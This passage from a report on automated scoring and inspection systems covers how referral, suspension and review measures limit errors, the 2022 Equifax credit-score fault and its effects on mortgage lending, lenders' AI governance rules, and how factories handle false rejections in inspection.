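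The staff who handle the loans afterwards shouldn't know which ones are in the sample, because they might watch those borrowers more closely. If the bank samples 1 in 100 refused applicants and uses the results to train its next model, it should count each sampled applicant 100 times so that the sample represents everyone who was refused.

Systems that defer to experts need a similar precaution, because they get feedback on the machine's accuracy only in the cases they refer. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) study a language model that answers questions or passes them to an expert. If answers at a certain confidence level are correct 80% of the time, the first five an expert checks have about a one-in-three chance of all being correct. A system that took five correct answers as proof of reliability would stop referring such answers and get no more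 feedback to correct its mistake. The researchers' method uses a cautious low estimate of accuracy until it has enough evidence, so it refers more cases at the start.

Random bypass is unacceptable where a single false acceptance could kill someone. A hospital can't let through a random sample of prescriptions that its software has blocked as overdoses. It can ask a second pharmacist to examine them instead, just as a factory can re-inspect rejected parts.

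### Correcting decisions already made

When a bank corrects faulty scores, the refusals based on them still stand. To find the people affected, the bank needs a record of each decision that includes the score and its inputs, the version of the model, the cut-off and the action that followed. It can then recalculate the scores and list every decision that would have been different.

In the 20-point shift example, the list would contain 4,000 refused applicants. If 40% of them still want the loan, the bank can help 1,600, far more than would have appealed on their own. The other 2,400 may have borrowed elsewhere at a higher rate or given up the purchase, so the bank can help more applicants if it acts quickly.

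Some actions are easier to reverse than others. During the November outage, Cloudflare's email product failed to move some messages automatically, and the company later reviewed and repaired all the affected messages. It could not do the same for visitors who had seen an error page and left.

The correction also has to reach every system that copied the score. An undeclared consumer, such as the collections department in the previous section, will not be on the list unless the bank controls who can read the scores and logs each use. The department also needs to hear about the correction before it takes effect, because it has lowered its own limit to compensate for the fault. The main drawbacks are storage and privacy, since the bank has to keep personal data about people who never became its customers.

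### Which measure suits which fault

| Fault | Measures that help | Measures that do little |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | Referral band; an independent second check | Suspension, because the average score doesn't move |
| Common shift | Suspension; volume limit if the shift is large; records for correcting decisions | Referral band, because the shift carries cases past its edges |
| Stale data | Expiry dates on the score and its inputs | Suspension, because old scores look normal |
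| Missing scores | A separate value for "none" and a default for each rule | Expiry dates |

Suppose a fault doubles every estimated risk, and the band runs from 2% to 80%. Applicants with a true risk between 1% and 2%, who may be the bank's largest group, now go to an officer unnecessarily. Those between 40% and 80% should have seen an officer, but the rule refuses them automatically. The band still prevents the worst mistakes, such as refusing someone with a true risk of 5%, but it gives officers more applications to review.

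Random bypass doesn't appear in the table because it measures false rejections without preventing any. It can reveal a long-lasting shift that the other checks missed, but only after the borrowers have had time to repay or default.

### Exchanging one error for another

One objection to damping is that it often just trades one kind of error for the other. When Cloudflare's bot system fails open, it blocks fewer genuine visitors but also lets bots in. The same happens when a bank reaches its limit on refusals and approves everyone else.

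The objection is correct, but approving a customer who defaults rarely costs the same as refusing a good one. Suppose the bank loses its scores for an hour, and 5% of the 200 people who apply in that time would default. Approving everyone leads to 10 defaults, which cost 100,000. Refusing everyone turns away 190 good customers, which costs 190,000. Approving everyone is cheaper, although a manager who watches only the default rate would refuse everyone.

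If word spreads and ten extra fraudsters apply in that hour, approving everyone becomes the more expensive choice. The closed default would also be cheaper if each wrong approval cost 20,000, so a default that suits small loans may not suit mortgages. Sending all 200 applications to officers who made no mistakes would cost only 40,000, but the bank would need enough officers.

### When the reviewers cannot keep up

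Most of these measures send more cases to human reviewers, who may not have time for them. Suppose that 40 of the 200 applications an hour normally fall in the referral band, and each review takes 20 minutes. Fourteen officers can handle 42 an hour. If the bank suspends the gate, all 200 need a review, which would take 67 officers. With fourteen, the queue grows by 158 an hour and reaches 474 after three hours.

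Once the gate works again, the officers can handle only two extra cases an hour. Clearing the queue by hand would take 237 working hours, or more than six weeks. Putting the waiting applications through the repaired gate first is much faster. If a fifth of them fall in the band, about 95 remain for the officers, who need a little over six working days to clear them. Cloudflare had a similar problem when its system recovered and a backlog of login attempts overwhelmed the customer dashboard. It solved this by adding computing capacity, which is easier to find at short notice than trained loan officers.

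Tired reviewers also make more mistakes. In *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, Zhang, Rosewarne and Nguyen (2026) point out that existing methods for deciding when to refer a case to a person assume that the person performs equally well however many cases they have already seen. Their method uses fatigue curves from psychology, and it outperformed the others on several datasets. An officer who normally removes half of the expected error cost might remove only a quarter after a long day, so her band should then shrink from 4%–60% to 8%–20%.

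The length of the queue should also affect the band. Saketos and colleagues add the cost of waiting to the cost of a review. If each day of delay costs the bank 10 per application and the queue is 20 days long, a review costs 400 instead of 200. Even a perfect officer should then see only cases between 4% and 60%. In their tests on medical exam questions, taking the queue into account reduced costs when the experts were slow, but made no difference when they could keep up. Their model assumes that experts are always right, so it probably refers too many cases.

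A bank can't narrow the band while the gate is suspended, because it no longer trusts the scores that define the band. It needs a cruder plan, such as going back to the previous version of the model, approving only small loans, or telling applicants they will have to wait. It should test the plan before it needs it. In April 2026, for example, more than 200 Cloudflare employees took part in a drill of the company's emergency procedures. A bank could switch off its gate for an hour on a quiet morning and measure how long the queue takes to clear.

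## Loan origination

Loan origination is everything a lender does between receiving an application and paying out the loan. An American mortgage application usually passes through several organisations, each using a number or finding from an earlier one. Two of them, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, are government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from lenders and package them into securities for investors. They also run software that checks whether a mortgage qualifies for purchase, so a lender often consults its buyer's software before making the loan.

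### From credit file to investor

Loan origination starts with the credit file, in which a credit agency keeps the payment histories it receives from card companies, car lenders and debt collectors. People can dispute entries in their files. Equifax, one of the three nationwide American agencies, processes about 765,000 disputes a month, according to the CFPB's *Consent Order* (2025), which Equifax accepted without admitting or denying the regulator's findings. It forwards most disputes about debts to the company that reported the debt, and that company answers with a two-digit code. The CFPB found that Equifax accepted the answer without review in the vast majority of disputes. The file is informational for the loan decision, but the two-digit code is gating for the dispute because it determines what the file will contain.

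The agency then calculates attributes from the file, such as the age of the oldest account or the number of credit inquiries in the past month. A scoring model turns the attributes into a score. Agencies sell both scores and attributes, and some lenders use the attributes to build their own scores.

A mortgage lender typically orders a report that merges the files of all three agencies. If the borrower has three scores, the middle one becomes the representative score. For joint applications, Fannie Mae's software, Desktop Underwriter, averages the borrowers' middle scores.

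Many mortgages also have to meet a minimum score. Desktop Underwriter used to require 620, but Fannie Mae removed that minimum for applications entered from 16 November 2025, as National Mortgage News' *Fannie Mae updates credit score language in DU update* reports. The software now applies its own assessment of credit risk. Manually underwritten loans still have minimum scores, and Fannie Mae's *Selling Policy Communications* lists a revised set for loans sold from 22 February 2027.

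Desktop Underwriter's most useful finding for a lender is "Approve/Eligible", which means that the loan meets the software's credit risk standards and Fannie Mae's purchase rules. Freddie Mac's equivalent program is Loan Product Advisor. When Fannie Mae buys the loan, it applies price adjustments that depend partly on the representative score, and lenders usually pass these on to the borrower. Investors then buy securities backed by pools of such loans.

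| Step | Signal | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Credit file | Payment history | Informational |
| Credit agency | Score and attributes | Informational |
| Minimum score | Above or below the limit | Gating if software applies it; advisory if an officer does |
| Automated underwriting | "Approve/Eligible" or another finding | Advisory for the lender's approval; gating for a sale on the software's terms |
| Pricing | The borrower's score band | Gating, because the band sets the charge |
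| Sale to investors | Data about the pool of loans | Informational for the decision to buy |

### Why lenders treat a recommendation as a gate

Desktop Underwriter's finding is advisory for the lender's decision because a loan officer still has to approve or refuse the application. The officer can refuse an applicant with an "Approve/Eligible" finding, or look for another way to lend to an applicant without one.

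The lender's contract with its investor makes it expensive to lend without an "Approve/Eligible" recommendation. A lender that sells a mortgage to Fannie Mae promises that the loan meets certain requirements, and may have to buy the loan back if these promises, called representations and warranties, turn out to be false. The recommendation makes the loan eligible for relief from some of them. Without it, the lender has to underwrite the loan manually under separate requirements, find another buyer or keep the loan.

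In a made-up example, a lender earns $4,000 by selling a $400,000 mortgage, and buying a loan back costs it $80,000 on average. A 5% chance of having to buy the loan back would reduce the expected profit to zero. An officer who is confident in an applicant may still be unable to justify that risk, and a lender that needs the sale money to fund its next loans can't keep many mortgages. A recommendation can therefore determine the outcome even though the officer is free to ignore it.

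The finding acts as a gate mainly when it is unfavourable, because it then removes the easiest way to sell the loan. A favourable finding does not oblige anyone to lend, and a lender may add stricter rules of its own. Averaging the finding's influence over all applications would hide this difference, so a lender should measure the influence of favourable and unfavourable findings separately. As in the SCHUFA case, the effect of the output depends on how heavily the next organisation relies on it.

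### What failed at Equifax

On 17 March 2022, Equifax changed the code on its Online Model Server, which calculated scores for lenders. According to the CFPB, the change put test code into live use, and some attributes that depend on the current date used a fixed date instead. Models such as FICO's then calculated scores from these incorrect attributes.

The CFPB does not give the fixed date. If it was, for example, a year in the past, an account opened three years ago would look two years old, which would tend to lower the score. A loan inquiry from last week would fall after the fixed date and might not count, which would tend to raise the score. The payment history in the file and the scoring formula would both still be correct, so a test of either one alone would not have found the fault.

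In a statement on 2 August, Equifax (2022) said it made the fix on 6 April. The CFPB gives the date as 8 April, and Equifax now does too, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Atlanta’s Equifax to pay $100M after miscalculating credit scores* (2026). The difference matters because Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac wrote correction rules for credit reports that lenders obtained up to 6 April, as TENA Companies noted at the time. If the later date is right, some faulty scores fell outside those rules.

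### How many scores moved

Published counts range from 139,000 to about 4 million people, because they measure different things.

| People | What the count includes |
|---|---|
| About 4 million | Any score or attribute that the fault changed and Equifax sent to a third party |
| More than 600,000 | Scores at least 10 points too low |
| Fewer than 300,000 | Scores that shifted by 25 points or more |
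| 139,000 | Scores at least 25 points too low |

The largest number is the size of the group covered by a lawsuit, according to Orrick's *Court grants preliminary approval of $100M FCRA class settlement* (2026). The 300,000 comes from Equifax's August 2022 statement, and the other two figures come from the CFPB, which relied on Equifax's analysis. If the two counts of 25-point changes cover the same people, up to about 160,000 had scores at least 25 points too high. Lenders may have approved some of them by mistake or charged them too little.

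Mortgage scores changed less often, and usually only slightly. *Equifax Telling Lenders Of Potential Errors In Credit Scores* (National Mortgage Professional, 2022) cites an unnamed source who had seen what Equifax told credit report resellers. About 88% of the mortgage scores from the affected server did not change, fewer than 9% moved by 10 points or less, fewer than 3% by 11 to 20 points, and fewer than 1% by more than 20. Freddie Mac (2022) also told investors that the error might have affected 12% of Equifax credit reports.

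Judging by these figures, a check on average scores would probably have missed the fault. Even if every change went in the same direction and the largest ones averaged 40 points, the average mortgage score would have moved by less than 2 points, which a small change in the mix of applicants could also cause. Scoring the same 50 files with the old and new code would have been far more effective, because if 12% of scores change, there is a better than 99% chance that at least one of the 50 will differ.

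Fortune (2022) reports that Equifax's faulty scores went to car, mortgage and card lenders, including JPMorgan Chase and Wells Fargo. Insurers also received affected data, according to the notice to consumers in the *Class Settlement Agreement and Release* (2026). Lenders that had bought attributes to calculate their own scores got wrong results from models that Equifax didn't run.

### How many decisions changed

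There is no public count of the people who were refused a loan or charged more because of the error. In August 2022, Equifax (2022) said its initial analysis indicated that only "a small number" of those whose scores had shifted may have received a different decision. The CFPB concluded that thousands of people may have been offered worse terms.

Both descriptions could be true. Suppose every lender used a single cut-off, with 0.2% of applicants at each score point near it. Of the 461,000 people whose scores were 10 to 24 points too low, at least 2% would cross the cut-off, and of the 139,000 with larger errors, at least 5%. That makes about 16,000 people. It is a small share of the 4 million in the lawsuit, but each of the 16,000 could have lost a loan. (The calculation assumes that each person applied once and that the score alone determined the decision, which was not true of many lenders.)

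Equifax couldn't make an exact count from its own records, because it knew the scores but not the lenders' cut-offs. It calculated what each score would have been without the fault and sent the results to lenders, who could then reapply their rules. A lender that had not kept the cut-off and the other inputs for each decision could not do this reliably.

### Who benefited from the correction

Lenders first heard about the error around 20 May, about six weeks after the fix, according to the source quoted by National Mortgage Professional. Equifax was not notifying consumers at that stage. In August it advised anyone who thought the error had affected a loan decision to contact the lender. Applicants could hardly have known whether it had, because the error did not change the credit reports that people can check for mistakes.

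Fannie Mae's *Equifax Coding Issue* (24 June 2022) set out rules for loans already made. Lenders didn't have to reassess the borrower because of this error alone. The loan remained eligible even if the corrected score was below the minimum, as long as the original score had met it. Fannie Mae would not require the lender to buy the loan back for this reason, and if the loan was rated "Approve/Eligible", the lender kept its relief from the promises it had made about the loan.

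For pricing, however, Fannie Mae recalculated its charges from the corrected representative score. For loans that had gone through Desktop Underwriter, it obtained the corrected scores from Equifax and repriced the loans unless the lender objected within 45 days. For other loans, the lender had to get the corrected score and send evidence by 31 March 2023. The letter contains no instruction on whether lenders should pass a lower charge on to the borrower, whose interest rate was already fixed or agreed.

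Arch MI, which insures lenders against mortgage losses, took the same approach and did not cancel cover solely because of the error. This kept one credit agency's mistake from leading to buy-backs and insurance disputes.

The rules could not help someone whom a lender had wrongly refused, because that person had no loan to reprice or keep. Fannie Mae's letter protects a borrower who got a mortgage with a reported score of 625 when the true score was 610, but it does not cover an applicant who was refused at 610 when the true score was 625. Fannie Mae did not cause this difference, and it could not have ordered lenders to find refused applicants, because it had bought no loans in those cases. But an investor that judges a fault by the loans it owns misses the wrongful refusals at the cut-off.

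Compensation has taken more than four years. In September 2023 a federal judge allowed claims under the Fair Credit Reporting Act to continue but dismissed a negligence claim because the plaintiffs could not identify a duty of care that Equifax owed them (Maatman, Riley and McCormack, *FCRA Class Action Survives Equifax’s Motion To Dismiss*, 2023). In August 2026 Equifax agreed to pay $100 million, while denying that it broke the law. The court gave preliminary approval on 17 August, and the final hearing is due on 22 January 2027 (Gibbs Mura, *Landmark $100 Million Settlement Reached in Equifax Credit Score Misreporting Class Action*).

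Everyone who files a valid claim will receive the same amount. The lawyers may ask for up to a third of the fund plus $500,000 in expenses, and the first notices cost up to $1.5 million. That would leave about $65 million, or $16 each if all 4 million people claim and $160 if a tenth do. Equal payments avoid the need to prove what each lender would have decided, but someone who lost a mortgage would get as much as someone whose score moved by one point.

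Equifax made a second coding error in March 2022 that duplicated debt-collection entries in 46,400 credit files. It corrected the code on 12 April but did not finish removing the duplicates until at least November. A wrong entry can affect every new score until someone deletes it, while a wrong score usually stops causing harm once lenders request a new one.

### Where the chain enlarges or shrinks an error

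Using the middle of three credit scores is one of the strongest protections in the mortgage process. Suppose a borrower's correct scores are 690, 700 and 710, and a fault lowers the Equifax score by 25 points.

| Correct Equifax score | Scores after the fault | Representative score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 690 | 665, 700, 710 | 700 | 0 |
| 700 | 675, 690, 710 | 690 | −10 |
| 710 | 685, 690, 700 | 690 | −10 |

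The error falls from 25 points to 10 or disappears. If two people apply together and only one has a faulty score, averaging their scores cuts the 10-point error to 5. The protection is weaker when the other two agencies' scores are far apart. If those scores are 660 and 710, an Equifax score that drops from 700 to 675 is still the middle one, so the lender uses a score that is 25 points too low. A card issuer that buys a single score has no such protection.

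Score errors harm more people when lenders set prices by score band than when they apply a minimum score, where errors mainly affect people near the limit. Suppose charges change every 20 points and scores are evenly spread within each band. An error of 10 points moves half of the affected people into a worse band, and an error of 20 points or more moves everyone. If all 600,000 people whose scores were too low had faced such bands, about 370,000 would have changed band, compared with the 16,000 who would have crossed a single cut-off. Each would lose less than someone who fell below the cut-off. For example, an extra charge of 0.5% on a $300,000 mortgage is $1,500.

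A lender can also apply both a cut-off and a price band to the same person. A borrower whose score is wrongly low but still just clears the minimum gets the loan and pays too much for it, and a lender that counts only refusals would not record that harm.

Desktop Underwriter can reduce the effect of a scoring error because it uses the credit report as well as the score. The report was correct in spring 2022, so a wrong score did not necessarily lead to a wrong finding. Removing the 620 limit has therefore reduced the effect of a wrong score at one step. This does not help if entries in the report are wrong, as with the duplicated debts, because the score and the software's own analysis would then both be wrong.

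Selling attributes can also spread an error, because one wrong attribute can enter several companies' models, and each company then needs the correction. Equifax sent updated attributes to lenders that built their own scores, but each lender had to run its model again.

In its *Selling Notice* of June 2022, Fannie Mae reminded lenders that they are responsible for the accuracy of the credit data they submit to Desktop Underwriter. A lender can check whether an account belongs to the applicant, but it can't see a date error on an agency's server. It can only compare the three agencies' scores and ask about unusual gaps. A 10-point drop would rarely stand out, because the agencies' scores often differ by that much.

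### Why refusals leave no repayment record

A lender can't observe whether a rejected applicant would have repaid, so its records show its false acceptances but not its false rejections. This makes the effects of a scoring fault look more one-sided than they are.

Suppose a lender has a cut-off of 680 and its applicants default at the Fair Isaac rates given earlier. A fault gives scores below the cut-off to 1,000 applicants who belong in the 680–719 band, and scores above it to 1,000 who belong in the 640–679 band. The lender refuses the first group, although about 956 of them would have repaid. It accepts the second group, and about 89 default. Two years later, its records contain the 89 defaults but nothing about the 956 people. A manager who sees unexpected defaults just above 680 might raise the cut-off to 700 and turn away more people who would repay.

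Corrected scores can show that a fault caused a refusal, but not that the applicant would have repaid. Some refused applicants borrow elsewhere, and a credit agency may later have a record of those loans. But these applicants are not a fair sample of everyone refused, because another lender judged them worth the risk. A lender could learn more by approving a small random sample of the applicants it would otherwise refuse, as described earlier, but one bad mortgage can cost far more than a bad credit card account. The lender might also be unable to sell the loan if the applicant didn't meet the investor's rules.

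Mortgage lenders usually sell their loans, which delays the feedback further. The investor bears much of the loss from a default unless it can show that the lender broke promises it made when selling the loan. A lender that sells all its loans may therefore learn more about which loans it has to buy back than about which borrowers repay.

### Human and automated underwriting

The lender's discretion would protect applicants if human underwriters were good at finding the errors. Software and human underwriters are normally hard to compare, because lenders send the easy applications to the software and the hard ones to people. *Rise of the Machines*, by Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, avoids this problem with an experiment at a car lender that randomly assigned applications to software or a person. The loans the software underwrote were more profitable and defaulted less often.

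The random assignment makes it unlikely that the software had better applicants. But defaults and profits are measured only on loans the lender made, so they don't show how many good applicants either method refused. Car loans are also smaller and quicker to arrange than mortgages. The result is evidence against assuming that a human underwriter improves on the software's decisions, but the study didn't test whether people would catch an unusual fault such as Equifax's.

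*How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, 2022) examines how lenders use their discretion in mortgage decisions. It uses application records that lenders must report to the government, which include the applicant's credit score and debts and the underwriting software's recommendation. The software does not use race. Minority applicants had lower scores and more debt on average than white applicants, and were less likely to receive a favourable recommendation. These differences explain most of the gap in refusal rates between the two groups. A gap of 1 to 2 percentage points remained, and the researchers found signs that risk factors missing from their data explain at least part of it.

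This suggests that lenders' own discretion adds relatively little to the gap, which fits the view that investors' rules and software determine much of the decision before an officer exercises judgment. It does not prove that the software causes the refusals, because an officer who never saw the recommendation might refuse many of the same applicants. The remaining differences may still be unfair, since a rule that ignores race can rely on a score that is less accurate for some groups.

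Blattner and Nelson found that credit scores were noisier for minority mortgage applicants, largely because of thin credit files. Using a model of the mortgage market, they estimated that making scores equally precise for everyone would shrink the gaps in approval rates, and in how often lenders make the wrong decision, by about half. The size of this simulated effect depends on how lenders' behaviour is modelled. But the result suggests that differences in score precision can cause unequal refusals, which a lender could miss while applying the same cut-off to everyone.

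A thin file is also harder for a reviewer to compensate for than a date fault. When the software misreads a record, the officer can still find the correct information in it. With a thin file, the officer needs other evidence, such as rent payments or bank statements, and the investor has to accept it.

### What Freddie Mac and Fannie Mae require of lenders that use AI

Both companies now set rules for lenders' use of AI. Freddie Mac's *Guide Bulletin 2025-16* (2025) announced a governance framework for developing, deploying and overseeing AI and machine learning, effective 3 March 2026. The framework is in Sections 1302.2 and 1302.8 of the company's guide for lenders and servicers, the firms that collect mortgage payments. Lenders and servicers must show that their processes for mapping, measuring and managing AI risks are "in place, transparent and implemented effectively", as quoted by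 American Banker. They must also decide how much risk they will tolerate, manage their systems accordingly and watch for threats to the integrity of their data.

Fannie Mae's *Governance framework on use of artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), known as Lender Letter LL-2026-04, appeared on 8 April and took effect 120 days later, on 6 August. Fannie Mae updated the letter on 21 October. The April version applies to any company that uses AI or machine learning to originate loans for sale to Fannie Mae or to service loans on its behalf. The company must:

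- have policies for developing, using and maintaining its AI systems, and for measuring and managing their risks;
- explain those policies to the staff whose work involves AI;
- appoint an owner who reviews the policies at least once a year;
- comply with Fannie Mae's information security requirements;
- hold its vendors and subcontractors to standards that protect at least as well.

If Fannie Mae asks, the company must promptly disclose what types of AI it uses, why and how it uses them, and what safeguards it has.

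These rules have more force than the bank guidance in SR 26-2, which is not enforceable. Best Law Firms' *Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac Set New AI Standards for Mortgage Lenders* points out that they are conditions for selling loans to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. They also cover lenders that are not banks. Losing the ability to sell to the two companies could be worse than a fine for a lender that depends on those sales.

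The April letter leaves much of the content to the lender. It does not set a maximum error rate or require the lender to compare old and new code or count wrongful refusals. It also does not define AI or machine learning, so it is unclear whether every credit score counts as either. The date fault at Equifax was an ordinary programming error in the data a model used. A lender whose policy covered only the AI models it ran itself could have followed that policy carefully and still passed on the wrong score.

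The vendor rule and the duty to disclose are more useful here. A lender could use the vendor rule to require its score supplier to test each code change on stored files and report errors within days. Under the duty to disclose, a lender answering a request about the purpose and manner of a score's use would need to know whether the score only informs an officer, recommends a refusal or causes one. An inventory that lists each use and its cut-off would contain this information.

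The letter applies to companies that sell or service loans, so it sets no duties for Fannie Mae's own underwriting software, Desktop Underwriter. A fault in that software could affect every lender that relies on it, and no single lender's policy could prevent or correct it. A lender can still run a few closed applications through the software each week and check whether the findings change without a new rule or new data to explain the difference.

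## Quality control

False rejections are easier to count in quality control than in lending, because a factory can re-examine a rejected part, while a lender cannot observe whether a refused applicant would have repaid. False acceptances, which manufacturers call escapes, are harder to find because a defective part that passes inspection leaves the factory among many good ones.

### An automated inspection line

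On an automated inspection line, a controller triggers one or more cameras when a part arrives. A model searches the images for defects and scores what it finds. Rules turn these findings into a verdict, and the controller acts on it, for example by blowing the part into a reject bin.

*Region-Aware Multi-View Inspection Using Deep Learning and Domain-Informed Decision Fusion* (Krishnaraj and Chopade, 2026) describes a line that Bosch uses in series production to inspect needles for car fuel injectors. It turns each needle through a full circle while two cameras photograph it at 18 angles. One model outlines small defects on the seat, the region that contains the sealing line. Another classifies images of the shaft to find needles that are bent or badly aligned.

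A factory can use the same defect score in three ways:

- **A trend for engineers.** The score is informational if engineers only see a chart of it. *Artificial Intelligence-Based Quality Control of Pharmaceutical Tablets* describes a visible flaw in a tablet as the outward sign of a fault in the process, so a rise in chipped tablets may point to a worn tool or a wrong pressure setting.
- **A flag for an inspector.** The score is advisory for the decision to scrap the part, because the inspector makes that decision. If the line also diverts flagged parts to a bench, the score is gating for the part's route.
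- **Automatic ejection.** The score is gating, because the part goes into the bin without anyone looking at it.

### One million parts

Suppose a factory makes 1,000,000 parts, of which 1,000 are defective. The inspection system catches 98% of the defective parts and wrongly rejects 1% of the good ones. It rejects 980 defective parts and 9,990 good ones, so only about 9% of the rejects are defective. The other 20 defective parts pass inspection.

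The factory could have inspectors recheck the rejects. If they release 90% of the good ones and, by mistake, 10% of the defective ones, they save 8,991 good parts but raise escapes from 20 to 118.

| Use of the score | Good parts scrapped | Defective parts that escape | Manual inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trend only | 0 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Automatic ejection | 9,990 | 20 | 0 |
| Flag, with an inspector deciding | 999 | 118 | 10,970 |

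Re-inspection pays if the good parts it saves are worth more than the inspectors' time plus the cost of the extra defective parts that get through. If a part is worth $5 and an inspection costs $0.50, the factory saves $44,955 in parts and spends $5,485 on labour. The remaining $39,470 covers the 98 extra escapes only if they cost less than about $400 each on average. A defective bottle cap may cost less than that, but a defective brake component probably costs more.

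The factory can reduce escapes by having a second inspector check every part the first would release. If the second inspector has the same error rate as the first and their errors are independent, the extra escapes fall from 98 to about 10, but the factory has to do 9,089 more inspections and scraps 899 more good parts. The benefit is smaller if both inspectors tend to miss the same defects, such as hairline cracks.

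The engineers' chart can mislead them too. It normally shows a reject rate of 1.10%. If the number of defective parts doubled, the rate would rise only to 1.19%, because most rejects are good parts. If a dirty lens doubled the rate of false rejections instead, it would rise to 2.10%. Plotting only the parts that inspectors judge defective makes real changes easier to see, but it doesn't separate the two causes, because that count would rise by 47% if defects doubled and by 53% with the dirty lens. To tell them apart, the factory can run the same set of known good parts past the camera every day.

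### Results from factories

At Bosch, the rules applied to the model's output affected the results more than one might expect. Krishnaraj and Chopade tested the line on 380 needles, 104 of them defective. When any detection in any image was enough to reject a needle, the line caught all 104 defective needles but also rejected 57.6% of the good ones. Each needle has 18 seat images, so if errors are independent across images, a false detection in just under 5% of them would be enough to produce that rate.

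The researchers then applied ten rules based on Bosch's existing quality standards to the same detections. The rules ignore tiny marks and anything outside the needle's edge. They tolerate somewhat larger marks away from the sealing line, but reject a needle with two small marks on that line, or more than five tolerated marks in one image. The false rejection rate fell to 10.9%, and the inspection still caught all 104 defective needles.

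Testing the seat model alone would have understated the complete line's performance. In single images, the model found only 37% of the marked defects, and almost half of its detections were false. The line did better because a scratch that is invisible at one angle may be clear at the next, and one good view is enough to reject the needle.

The perfect catch rate is uncertain, because a line with no misses in 104 needles could still be missing almost 3% of defective ones. At a false rejection rate of 10.9%, the factory in the million-part example would also reject about 109,000 good parts. Krishnaraj works for Bosch, and Chopade was an intern there. The data are private, so outsiders cannot repeat the test.

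*AI-Driven Collaborative Assembly Line Inspection* (2026) reports on a pilot at Silverline, where a robot arm moved a camera over panels for kitchen appliances. Defect detection was about 85% accurate, and most errors were false alarms on white hoods. The accuracy figure is hard to interpret without the base rate of defects. Operators looked at the component 82% less often than before, which lightens their work but gives them fewer chances to notice a defect that the camera missed.

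### Replacing the second look with software

Re-inspecting flagged parts is tedious when nearly every flag is false, so some manufacturers want a second model to do part of it. *Towards Improved Research Methodologies for Industrial AI* (Pfab and Rothering, 2025) tests this on data from circuit-board production, where a camera system flags solder joints that may be faulty and inspectors find that about 99% of them are fine. The second model would release the joints it classified as fine and send the rest to the inspectors. The target was to remove at least 40% of the false alarms while releasing no more than 1% of the real defects.

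The researchers developed the models on the first half of the data and tested them on a random fifth of that half. Two types of model met both targets on average. They then ran these models on the second half, divided into five consecutive periods, as if the factory had installed them. One released between 5% and 9% of the real defects, the other between 10% and 15%, and both missed the target from the first period onwards. Production had changed over time, and the random split had hidden this by putting boards from the same weeks into both the training and the test data.

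This was a replay of old records, so it sent no faulty boards to customers. But it suggests that a factory should test an inspection model on parts made after those it was trained on. In the million-part example, a model that released 5% to 15% of the 980 defective rejects would add roughly 50 to 150 escapes, compared with the inspectors' 98. At the 1% rate found in the first test, it would add about 10.

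Pfab and Rothering point out that a model in this position also removes the evidence needed to check it, because no inspector records whether the parts it releases were good. They suggest inspecting a random sample of those parts. Suppose the model releases 60% of the good rejects in the example, and the share of defective rejects it releases rises from 1% to 10%. A sample of 300 released parts would then contain about five defective parts, up from an average of 0.5. An alarm set at three defective parts would catch the change about 86% of the time and would go off by mistake in about 1.4% of samples.

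### Measuring the inspectors

The inspectors' 10% error rate in the example is invented, so a factory needs to measure its own. One way is to give inspectors parts with known defects. *Comparing visual inspection methods for parenteral products in hospital pharmacy* used 16 glass vials, some clean and some containing glass particles, fibres or pieces of stopper. Three operators inspected each vial by hand and with a semi-automated method, giving 48 inspections per method. That is enough to reveal a serious weakness but not to distinguish an error rate of 5% from one of 10%.

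Anyone comparing published error rates has to check how each paper defines its terms. The pharmacy researchers call a good vial rated bad a "false negative", while Krishnaraj and Chopade call the same mistake a false positive.

A machine can also be used to check human inspectors. *Intelligent Foreign Particle Inspection Machine for Injection Liquid Examination* (2009) describes a test in which experienced workers inspected bottles of glucose solution, a machine re-inspected the ones they passed, and workers then looked again at the machine's rejects. This order shows how many bad bottles people miss. Usually, people check only what the machine rejects, which shows how many good bottles it wrongly rejects. Re-inspection can't reveal defects that the machine also misses, although the machine detected about 99% of 112 bottles chosen because they contained typical particles.

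### When the score adjusts the machine

A wrong verdict on one part normally affects only that part. If the inspection system also adjusts the machine that makes the parts, its errors affect everything the machine makes afterwards.

Suppose a controller uses a camera to keep the diameter of ground needles on target, and the camera reads 0.004 mm too wide. The controller grinds off more metal until the reading matches the target, so every needle is 0.004 mm too thin. The inspection chart still shows the needles on target because it uses the same camera. An engineer can find the fault only by measuring with a separate gauge.

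Adjusting a machine in response to random variation can make its parts vary more. Suppose the machine is already centred on the target and its parts vary randomly around it with a standard deviation σ. If the controller responds to each part by correcting a fraction k of its deviation, the variance of the parts rises from σ² to 2σ²/(2 − k). Correcting the full deviation (k = 1) doubles the variance. If the tolerance limits are 3σ from the target, about 2.7 parts in 1,000 fall outside them without correction, and about 34 do with full correction.

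A gentler correction with k = 0.2 raises the number only to about 4.4 in 1,000, but it reacts more slowly to real drift in the machine. About 11% of a sudden shift would remain after ten parts. The best value of k depends on how much the machine drifts compared with how much its parts vary at random.

A score for visible defects is a weaker basis for adjustment than a diameter, because it doesn't show which setting is wrong or in which direction. In the million-part example, ten out of eleven rejects are good parts. A controller that slowed a press whenever rejects increased could be responding to the dirty lens, and the new setting might create real defects. A factory can limit this risk by letting the controller make small corrections itself and asking an engineer to approve larger ones, which makes the output advisory for those larger corrections.

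### Rejected parts as training data

Rejected parts are a convenient source of training data because defective parts are rare and the reject bin contains most of them. But if the developers in the example label every ejected part "defective" and every accepted part "good", 91% of the "defective" labels are wrong, and so are the labels on the 20 escapes. A model trained on these labels mostly learns to repeat the old system's decisions.

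Using the inspectors' verdicts still leaves many parts mislabeled. The inspectors keep 882 defective parts and 999 good ones in the bin, so 53% of the parts they call defective are good. If a second, independent inspector with the same error rates checks those 1,881 parts, about 11% of the parts called defective both times will be good.

None of this corrects the labels on the escapes. About one in 49,000 of the 989,030 parts the system accepts is defective, so a random sample of 1,000 would contain a defective part only about 2% of the time. The factory learns more from parts that fail in later tests or come back from customers. If it trains a second model only on the reject bin, the training data will have no examples of the kinds of defect that the first model never catches.

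### Draft Annex 22 and medicine factories

Medicine manufacturers in the EU follow good manufacturing practice (GMP), guidelines meant to make every batch safe and consistent. A proposed addition, Annex 22, covers AI. According to the European Commission's *Stakeholders’ Consultation on EudraLex Volume 4*, inspectors working with the European Medicines Agency (EMA) drafted it together with PIC/S, an international scheme for cooperation between medicines inspectorates.

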